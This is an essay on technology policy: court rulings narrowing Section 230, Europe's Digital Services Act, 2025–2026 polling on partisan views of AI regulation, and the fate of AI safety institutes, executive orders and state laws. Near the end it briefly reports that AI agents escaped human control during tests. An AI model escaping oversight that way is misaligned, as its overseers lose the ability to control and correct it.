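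The Senate had passed an earlier version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never took it up. This time the House passed its own package, and the two houses were still negotiating when Liu (2026) wrote *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. By November Durbin and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley had placed another bill in the Senate's draft of the annual defense act. It would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. Durbin had only a few weeks left before retiring (Mollenkamp 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*), so his sunset bill will need a new lead Democrat in the next Congress.

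### Courts and states change the rule

While Congress argued, lawyers got around Section 230's protection by suing over how a platform worked instead of what its users had posted. In an early success, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents of young men who had died in a high-speed car crash argued that a Snapchat feature displaying a user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, let the case proceed because Snap had designed the feature itself.

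In 2024 the Third Circuit went further, ruling that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own speech. TikTok had recommended videos of a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died trying it. Goldman thinks the ruling effectively repeals Section 230 in the states under that court, since almost every platform chooses which posts to show.

Lawsuits over social media addiction used the design argument on a much larger scale. Thousands of families, school districts and states sued Meta and other companies over features such as notifications and endless scrolling. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. A New Mexico verdict had come a day earlier (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026).

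Meta argued that Section 230 should defeat the woman's claim because she had been addicted to other people's content, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge let the $6 million verdict stand. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reported that in April the state's highest court rejected the same defense in a suit by the state, reasoning that the alleged harm came from Instagram's design rather than the posts.

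The Ninth Circuit's ruling of 10 August 2026 concerned when a company can appeal. A trial judge had decided that Section 230 barred some claims against Meta but not others. Defendants normally cannot appeal until a case is over. Judges make an exception for rights that a trial would destroy, such as a right never to face trial, and Meta said Section 230 gave it such a right.

The court disagreed and held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. In the opinion, available on FindLaw as *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen points out that Congress can grant immunity from suit explicitly, as it did for companies that supply treatments in a public health emergency. The court did not decide whether Section 230 defeated the claims, as EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the plaintiffs, noted in *Ninth Circuit Rules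 That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

Techdirt editor Mike Masnick argued in the site's *section 230* that this removed the most valuable part of the law, its ability to end weak cases at the earliest moment. He is partly right. Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start if Section 230 applies. But a company that loses at that stage may now have to pay for years of evidence-gathering and a trial before a higher court considers the question, and many will prefer to settle.

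Meta's trial against four of the states began in Oakland the following week. On 26 August the company agreed to pay $17 billion to end the trial and the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). It also promised a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours and stronger age checks. Attorneys general from both parties had led the investigation. They could agree because each state was enforcing its existing consumer protection laws, so nobody needed to write a successor to Section 230.

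Almost all of the Section 230 text that protected Facebook in 2004 is still in place, but it provides much less protection. The deal binds only Meta, and lawyers negotiated its terms. Other companies have to guess from court rulings which features are legally safe, and those rulings differ between regions.

### Would repeal make things worse?

Daphne Keller, a Stanford researcher and former Google lawyer, set out the defenders' case in *Statement of Daphne Keller* (2026), written for the March hearing. Without Section 230, Keller argues, a platform's only safe choices would be to delete anything that might bring a lawsuit or to stop moderating and leave users with scams and pornography. Repeal would also not make platforms liable for most hate speech or false information, because the Constitution protects much of it.

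Keller's best evidence comes from areas the shield does not cover. Under copyright law and Europe's "right to be forgotten", people can demand that companies remove material. Google reported that nearly half the web pages people asked it to remove from European search results did not legally qualify. Companies can save money by complying with demands without checking them. Google has an interest in the matter, but its figures probably understate how often smaller firms do this.

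The cost of lawsuits also falls unevenly. The video sites Veoh and YouTube faced similar copyright suits and won on nearly identical grounds. YouTube survived more than $100 million in legal fees, but Veoh went bankrupt. Keller takes this as a reason to be wary of large companies that say they are ready to accept reform, because they can afford the consequences better than their rivals can.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied for the critics in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026). Some critics think Congress needed only the clause that protects the removal of posts, which dealt with the Prodigy problem. Judges could then have developed rules for online harms case by case, as they did for other businesses. Others defend the statute but think the court in *Zeran* read it far too broadly. Carson did not choose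 between these views, but objected that Congress shielded a whole industry in 1996, when only 7% of Americans had internet access and nobody could foresee what the industry would become.

The narrower clause would probably not have been enough. Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy over a post that Prodigy had left up, and the clause protects decisions to take posts down. A court might have stretched it to cover Prodigy, but companies could not have counted on that. The argument against the *Zeran* ruling is stronger, although Carson himself thinks the ruling was not unreasonable given how little guidance Congress had provided. A company that ignores a specific and credible warning is in a different position from one that never knew, and other businesses face lawsuits when they ignore such warnings.

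The critics can also answer the point about small firms, because a law can set lighter duties for such firms. The hardest question is what counts as design. Keller accepts rules on data collection but warns that a rule about which posts an algorithm recommends can in effect regulate speech. Features such as autoplay and notifications fall in between. The 2026 verdicts suggest that juries will accept claims about such features, but it is too early to know whether the companies will respond by changing the features or by removing more speech.

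Carson is more concerned that Congress will repeat the pattern with AI. He calls Section 230 a "meta-law", one that settles who will govern a new industry before anyone knows how to govern it. He argues that such a law tends to be the last major one because it strengthens those who would resist a correction. He thinks Section 230 does not cover a chatbot's answers, since the company that built the chatbot helped create them, but he wants Congress to say so before courts decide otherwise. He also opposes blocking state AI laws without putting a federal system in their place.

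### How Europe kept its rule and added to it

The European Union adopted its own liability shield in 2000, in a directive on electronic commerce. A company that stores users' material is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it removes the content quickly once it finds out. Governments may not require companies to monitor everything their users post. Under the directive, AOL could have lost its protection after Zeran complained.

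In 2022 the EU carried these provisions over, almost word for word, into the Digital Services Act, which the European Parliament approved by 539 votes to 54. It added a clause for the problem that had worried Cox and Wyden, so that a company does not lose its protection merely by looking for illegal content. It also added duties that grow with a company's size:

- **All hosting services** must let people report illegal content and must give users reasons when they remove a post.
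- **Larger platforms** must also let users appeal, while the smallest firms are mostly exempt.
- **Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU** must assess the risks they create every year, reduce them, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue.

European lawmakers had an easier starting point because a company's protection already depended on how it responded to illegal content it knew about. They could regulate how companies handle complaints without first debating whether to remove that protection. The act also leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU and national laws. Countries that disagree about hate speech could therefore agree on how a platform should deal with a report of it, much as Sunstein would have expected. American lawmakers could copy the rules on complaints and appeals, but many of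 them want to change which legal speech stays online, and the Constitution limits how far they can go.

It probably also helped that most of the largest platforms are American, so European politicians were mainly imposing duties on foreign companies, as the nuclear treaty's main sponsors had mainly imposed duties on other countries. This has also led to foreign opposition. When the European Commission issued its first fine under the act in December 2025, €120 million against Elon Musk's company X, the Trump administration called it an attack on American business. The fine was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers, not for the posts X had left up.

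Critics inside and outside Europe object to the act for the same reason Keller objects to repeal. They say companies still have a reason to remove lawful posts when someone complains, and the right of appeal helps only users who appeal. Masnick, in Techdirt's *intermediary liability*, blames European regulation and court rulings for the weakness of Europe's platforms, although those platforms trailed American ones long before 2022.

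The liability protection in the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 has lasted for more than 25 years, but the duties added by the Digital Services Act have applied in full only since February 2024. The EU also has no single government that can pass from one party to another. A new majority could repeal the act only with a proposal from the Commission, a vote in the Parliament and the support of most national governments.

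## Surveys and experiments on party division over AI

Most Americans formed an opinion about AI within a few years of ChatGPT's release in 2022, whereas for two decades few voters had one about Section 230. By late 2026 majorities of both parties wanted more regulation of AI, though the share was larger among Democrats. The parties' opinions of some AI companies had also moved apart since 2024, and partisan gaps were widest when a question mentioned Donald Trump.

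### Support for regulation

Early in 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said too little and 8% said too much. Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the center, said the demand for regulation was "not a partisan issue". Majorities of both parties did say "too little", but the share was 24 points higher among Democrats (77%) than among Republicans (53%).

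The center repeated the question in June and July, mostly with the same people, and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The total rose to 68%. The gap between the parties went from 24 points to 22, but with samples of this size it has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way, so the change could be sampling error.

Three more polls followed in October. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reported a University of Southern California (USC) survey of 2,980 adults. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came from Navigator Research, a progressive project that also advises politicians on messaging. The Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026) reported the party figures from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters.

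| Poll | Date in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | October | Government is doing too little | 86% | 68% | 18 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in Sun Media | October | Support stricter regulation | 80% | 61% | 19 |
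| Navigator Research | October | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 |

When people say whether government has done too little, they are partly judging a Republican administration. Some Republicans may want more rules but not want to criticize the president, which would help explain why the parties differ least on a question about what people want. Differences between the samples could also explain this.

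A better test of whether AI has become a partisan issue is to compare it with an older one. In November 2025 Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns against blocking state AI laws, commissioned a poll of 2,257 likely voters. It asked whether they worried more about too much or too little government regulation, first of AI and then of business in general. The group's *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 65% of Democrats but only 25% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation of business. For AI, the figures were 71% and 62%. Many Republicans who are usually wary of regulation evidently make an exception for AI.

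Several of these polls come from groups with a stake in the result. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans would support a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release (reported in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). But pollsters with other leanings get similar totals. Rasmussen Reports, whose results have often leaned Republican, put support for regulation at 64% of likely voters in September 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*).

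### Feelings about AI and AI companies

The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. On a widely used question, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but their figure fell nine points after 2023, while the Democratic figure rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.

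The two parties may have been level only briefly, as Democrats' concern overtook Republicans'. Later polls used different questions, but Democrats were more worried in all of them. In the summer 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to affect the country badly over ten years. In October, Navigator Research found that 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

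Republicans and Democrats have also moved apart in their views of some AI companies. The Axios Harris Poll 100 rates the reputations of the best-known companies in America each year. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia and Meta. In the May 2026 edition, Axios reported, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

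Anthropic's gap was only one point. Earlier in the year, the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Voters may therefore be judging each company partly by its relations with the president, although one company is weak evidence for that. If so, a safety rule could lose Republican support because a company Republicans distrust asked for it, or Democratic support because it seemed to suit OpenAI.

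### Trust in who should regulate

People who agree that AI needs rules can still disagree about who should write them. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, the Pew Research Center asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States at least somewhat and 33% trusted the European Union. Among Democrats, 36% trusted the United States and 54% trusted the European Union.

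In January 2026, 63% of registered voters told Fox News pollsters that they lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same share as in 2023, when Joe Biden was president. This suggests that trust in government doesn't depend on who is running it, but the total could also have stayed the same if Republicans' confidence rose while Democrats' fell.

Voters also don't agree on an alternative. Navigator Research gave them a list and asked them to pick the three bodies they trusted most to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%, and AI companies and an international organization with 21% each. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead over the states.

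Neither party has a clear lead on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a September New York Times/Siena poll in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more and 40% trusted Democrats more. A week later, Rasmussen Reports said Democrats had a significant advantage. Both parties did much worse in the AP-NORC survey, which let people choose neither. Labow reported that 23% of its respondents trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Polls that omit this third option make the parties look more trusted than they are. Only about half of each party's own supporters thought their side was better on AI, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

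The parties differ most on questions that name politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better or worse than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI regulation also drew the most "about the same" answers, at 24%.

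*Trump and AI*, a September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation in AI. The parties differed much more on Trump's handling of AI policy, with 86% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans disapproving. Another 42% of Republicans were not sure, so many of the president's own voters had not yet connected their view of AI with their view of him.

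### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues looked for a division that comparing the parties' answers to single questions might miss. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026), they argued that politicians will find AI easier to exploit if voters already have theories about whom it helps and harms. In November 2023 they surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about AI's effects on wages, hiring, consumer prices and product quality, and about whether it would help workers do their jobs or replace them.

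They analyzed the answers with latent class analysis, which assumes the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 80% of the first but 20% of the second expect AI to lower wages. Suppose the same percentages expect less hiring, and the two answers are independent within each group. Then 64% of the first group and 4% of the second give both answers, so someone who gives both has a 94% chance of belonging to the first. The real analysis does this with many questions at once and estimates the groups themselves from the data.

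*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes four groups. Complementers think AI will make workers more capable, and Substituters think it will replace them. Skeptics doubt that AI will have the predicted effects, and Uncertains have no settled view. Substituters were more likely to want automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. People with a more hopeful view preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

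Borwein and colleagues found that these beliefs predicted how people voted and already divided them "along existing partisan lines". They concluded that politicians could easily make use of the split.

This is a warning rather than a forecast. The survey took place a year before Trump's second victory, and Pew Research Center figures show that concern among Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions between 2023 and 2025. A single survey also cannot establish whether beliefs about AI affect people's votes or whether people adopt their party's view of technology. The policies that Substituters prefer are also split between the parties. In the United States, limits on immigration are mostly a Republican cause, while taxes on automation are more popular with Democrats. Either party could appeal to these voters, and a safety law might get caught up in an argument about jobs that has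 little to do with dangerous models. Magistro, Borwein and Alvarez now have a two-year grant to track how such beliefs change.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most questions about AI's likely effects but differed more over policy. Democrats were more favorable to many policies, including rules to make sure that AI systems are safe and fair, audits of hiring software and higher corporate taxes.

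Even this gap halved in a year, from 32 points to 16. The share of Republican officials who thought government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68%, while the Democratic share rose from 75% to 84%. The officials had presumably not changed their general philosophy of government in that time, so ChatGPT and the publicity around it are the most likely reason for the shift.

### What happens when parties take sides

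According to the theory of partisan sorting, politicians take sides on an issue first and voters follow. Experiments on party cues test the second step. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave American students descriptions of two welfare plans, one much more generous than existing programs and one much harsher. When Cohen did not mention the parties, liberal students preferred the generous plan and conservative students the harsh one. When he told them which party supported a plan, liberals favored the harsh plan if Democrats backed it, and conservatives favored the generous one if Republicans did. The students said they had judged the plans on their merits, but thought party had more influence on other people's views.

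Cohen's participants were students who read about invented plans, with no opponents arguing against them. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), the political scientists Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard studied Danish parties that abruptly reversed their positions on two major welfare issues, unemployment benefits and early retirement, in 2010 and 2011. Slothuus and Bisgaard had interviewed the same voters several times around these events. They found that supporters of a party that switched changed their own opinions immediately and substantially, even when the new position contradicted what they had said before.

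Party cues are weaker when voters know more about a policy. In a 2011 study, the political scientist John Bullock gave people detailed descriptions of policies along with the parties' positions, and found that the details usually influenced them at least as much as the positions did.

Few voters know the details of a rule on testing AI models, so party cues could strongly influence their views, but those cues are mixed. Trump has resisted slowing AI development, while his ally Steve Bannon has called for federal action, as has the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, according to Sun Media. Rothschild described Democrats as lacking a common position. Voters may agree now partly because neither party has given its supporters a clear position to follow.

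A cue from Trump could also increase Republican support for regulation. In 2017 Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Many moved toward the position they were told he held, especially those who knew less about politics.

Voters do not always follow their party's leader. Trump supported building data centers throughout 2026, but the share of Republicans who opposed a new one in their area rose from 39% in the spring to 54% in the summer, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Among Democrats it rose from 57% to 69%. People can see a data center and worry about their electricity bills without a politician prompting them. They have no comparable experience of safety tests on unreleased models, so a party leader would probably have more influence over opinion on testing.

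An experiment on AI by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that campaigns against preemption (a federal ban on state AI laws), comes close to testing these effects. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in five Republican-leaning states and Michigan. Each person read about a congressional candidate with a randomly assigned party and position. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

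Voters in both parties favored candidates who supported liability. Republican-leaning voters were roughly neutral on preemption nationally, but in the 17 states where Trump had done best, they objected to Republican candidates who backed it. Republican leaders in Washington supported preemption at the time, so these voters were not simply following them.

The experiment varied a candidate's party and measured votes. A cue experiment would instead describe one policy to everyone, tell a random half that Trump or the Democrats supported it, and compare opinions of the policy. Toscano and Stone also warned against taking what people say about switching votes too literally. Elsewhere in the survey, they removed the names from quotations by Pope Leo, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others so that respondents would judge only the words. Repeating that question with the names attached for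 half the sample would be a cheap way to measure how much the speaker matters.

### How firm the support is

People can tell a pollster they support regulating AI without giving anything up, and few voters choose candidates based on the issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A politician who votes against a popular safety bill may therefore lose very little support.

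Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026 and 21% in October. By then AI was level with crime and taxes but far below the cost of living, which 61% chose. More public attention makes AI riskier for politicians to ignore, but it also gives each party more reason to claim the issue as its own.

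Individual opinions are also fairly unsettled. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same people in the spring and the summer how they expected AI to affect the country. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some of the change is ordinary measurement error, but the correlation still leaves plenty of room for persuasion.

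The choice of example affects the answers too. Toscano and Stone found that about 70% of voters thought AI companies should face major financial penalties if a chatbot gave instructions to a terrorist, but only 43% thought so if it gave a student incorrect help with studying. A campaign group can therefore get a large majority for "liability" by asking only about the first case. Neither question mentions the possible downsides of liability for users.

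The drawback of regulating AI that politicians mention most often is losing ground to China. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down to reduce that danger, even at the risk of falling behind other countries (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

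A Fox News poll of December 2025 seems to contradict this, since eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks and only two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara, 2025). But voters could choose "careful" in that poll without accepting that America would fall behind, whereas the Politico question made the possible loss explicit. Competition with China also divided the parties in the AP-NORC poll, where Republicans put more weight on it than Democrats did, although both gave similar importance to keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders). If opponents of a testing law can persuade voters that it would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, Republican support will probably fall well below the 61% who now say they want more regulation.

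## What happened to AI safety commitments when governments changed

Changes of government in Britain and the United States have directly tested whether a party keeps its rival's AI policy once it has the power to end it, which polls cannot establish. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. Each new government kept its country's institute for testing AI models but renamed it. But Trump ended the main federal legal duty on companies, and Labour was slow to write the one it had promised.

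### What Trump kept of Biden's policy

By the time Biden left office, his administration had secured pledges from AI companies, issued an executive order, opened a testing institute and written rules for the government's own use of AI, but Congress had put none of this into law.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledges in July 2023. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to guard the models against theft and to find ways of labeling AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September. The pledges were voluntary, so Trump had nothing to revoke, but the White House stopped asking about them. The leading developers kept testing their models, but they also had their own policies and customers who expected it, so it is hard to say how much of the testing the pledges caused.

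Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further, requiring developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time, and to share the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter, but had not finished it when Trump took office. A finished rule would have taken longer to undo, but without one the duty ended when Trump revoked the order.

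The rules for the government's own use of AI lasted much better. Biden's budget office sent agencies a binding memo in March 2024, and Trump's budget office replaced it in April 2025. Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two memos in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*. Both forbid agencies to use a "high-impact" system, such as one that helps to decide who gets a government benefit, until they have tested it, assessed its effects and arranged for human oversight and appeals. Each agency must still have a chief AI officer and publish a list of its AI systems. The 2024 lists covered more than 1,700 uses, 227 of them high-impact.

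Under the Trump version, agencies no longer have to tell people when a high-impact system has affected them, and they need only prevent discrimination that other laws already forbid. The White House described the new memo as a cut in the "onerous rules" of the Biden years, although most of the text carried over. Friedler and Selbst doubted that the administration would follow the memo because, they said, the administration often disregarded written legal requirements. The policy was also partly Trump's own, since he had signed an order on agencies' use of AI at the end of his first term. The memo binds only the government, so it does little about the dangers of the most powerful models.

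The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before release. That October more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits asked Congress to write the institute into law, but Congress did not.

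In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had been used as a cover for regulation and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He told the center to concentrate on national security and to evaluate foreign AI systems. But according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI still has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, using a process that the Biden administration set up.

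CAISI had little legal protection, but other factors may explain its survival. Testing placed little burden on the companies, and several of them had lobbied for it. The staff had skills that were scarce elsewhere in government. The original name was the part Republicans most disliked, and changing it let them keep the rest without seeming to adopt a Democratic policy.

### Britain's institute and the bills that never passed

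Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the world's first AI safety institute in November 2023. It has no statutory basis, so a minister could have closed it at any time. Labour won the 2024 election with a majority of more than 170 seats and kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

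The British institute is better evidence of cross-party agreement than CAISI, because no filibuster or court stood in the way of closing it. The Conservatives created the institute, and Labour supported it. Labour had criticized the Conservatives for relying on voluntary cooperation, and its manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In July 2024, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms.

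By the end of 2025 the government had still not published a bill. British newspapers reported that ministers had delayed it partly to avoid a clash with the Trump administration and partly to combine it with rules on copyright. Labour could have passed almost any bill through the House of Commons, so the change of government in Washington may have delayed the British law more than the change in London did.

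Canada's AI bill failed without a change of governing party. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have put duties on companies responsible for high-impact AI systems, but critics complained that it left most of the detail to later regulations. The bill spent well over a year in committee. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament would be prorogued, which ended the session and killed the unfinished bill.

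The Liberals won the April election under Mark Carney and could have brought the bill back. Instead, Evan Solomon, Carney's minister for AI, said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Canada's AI safety institute, which the Trudeau government had opened only in November 2024, continued to operate. Carney was from the same party as Trudeau, but like Trump he dropped the binding part of his predecessor's policy and kept the research part.

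### From Bletchley to Paris

Sunak also hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks describing which risks they considered intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to them. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to link their testing institutes in a network.

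The third summit met in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. About 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and warned against heavy regulation. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not address national security enough. It denied that it was following Washington.

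Summit declarations are not binding, so a new government does not have to withdraw from one, and the next meeting can focus on something else. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes international meetings turning from safety towards investment, national control of AI and wider use of it. It also finds that, despite the political change, agreement is emerging that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

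American states have since written that idea into law. The promise companies made in Seoul was voluntary, and some signatories missed its deadline, but it gave lawmakers a tested model of what they could require.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote and the state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied a version of the ban to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

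Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he had clearly lost. The ban's opponents also had different reasons. Blackburn wanted to protect children and Tennessee's law on imitating musicians' voices, many Democrats wanted to protect consumer and safety laws, and several Republican governors disliked Washington overriding the states. This was the kind of agreement Sunstein described, but senators agreed only on what to reject and did not have to endorse any particular state law.

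Republican leaders tried again that autumn to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and failed again. On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It set up a group in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states with laws they considered too burdensome. The Justice Department later joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms (Pillsbury, 2026). The order could not cancel state laws itself, because only Congress or a court can do that.

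States controlled by Democrats passed the two most important state laws on advanced AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable for failing to take reasonable care against catastrophes. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who reveal serious dangers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order. The act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Republican-led Texas also passed an AI law in 2025, but it mostly bans deliberate abuses, such as systems designed to encourage self-harm.

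Federalism gave these commitments a protection that Biden's order lacked. A California statute can stay in force when the president's party loses interest in AI safety, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026 despite White House hostility. But neither law has yet faced a change of governing party in its own state, so neither has been shown to be durable. Congress can also preempt both by majority vote if a bill gets past a filibuster.

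### The White House returns to safety testing

In 2026 the Trump administration began to rebuild some of what it had ended. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyber operations. Until then, Bullock writes, officials had dismissed concerns about AI's risks to national security and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to block state laws.

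In May, large AI companies agreed to share models with the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic, which it had labeled a "supply chain risk" in their dispute over military safeguards. The government could therefore work with a developer on one safety question while punishing it over another.

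Trump refused to sign one version of a new executive order on 21 May and signed another on 2 June. PBS reported that the signed version allowed less time for government reviews than some in the industry had expected. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have serious enough cyber abilities to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

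Biden's order required developers to give the government their test results, while Trump's lets the government test the models itself, but only if the developer agrees. Trump's order also moves much of the work from a civilian agency to the intelligence services. The administration finished the details of the voluntary scheme in August but had not released them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Unless the terms are published, people outside government will find it hard to tell whether the next administration has kept them.

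Trump's position changed sharply in September. After a summer in which AI agents had escaped human control during tests, he called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Ten days later he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with Xi Jinping's. On 29 September Trump signed a safety accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI.

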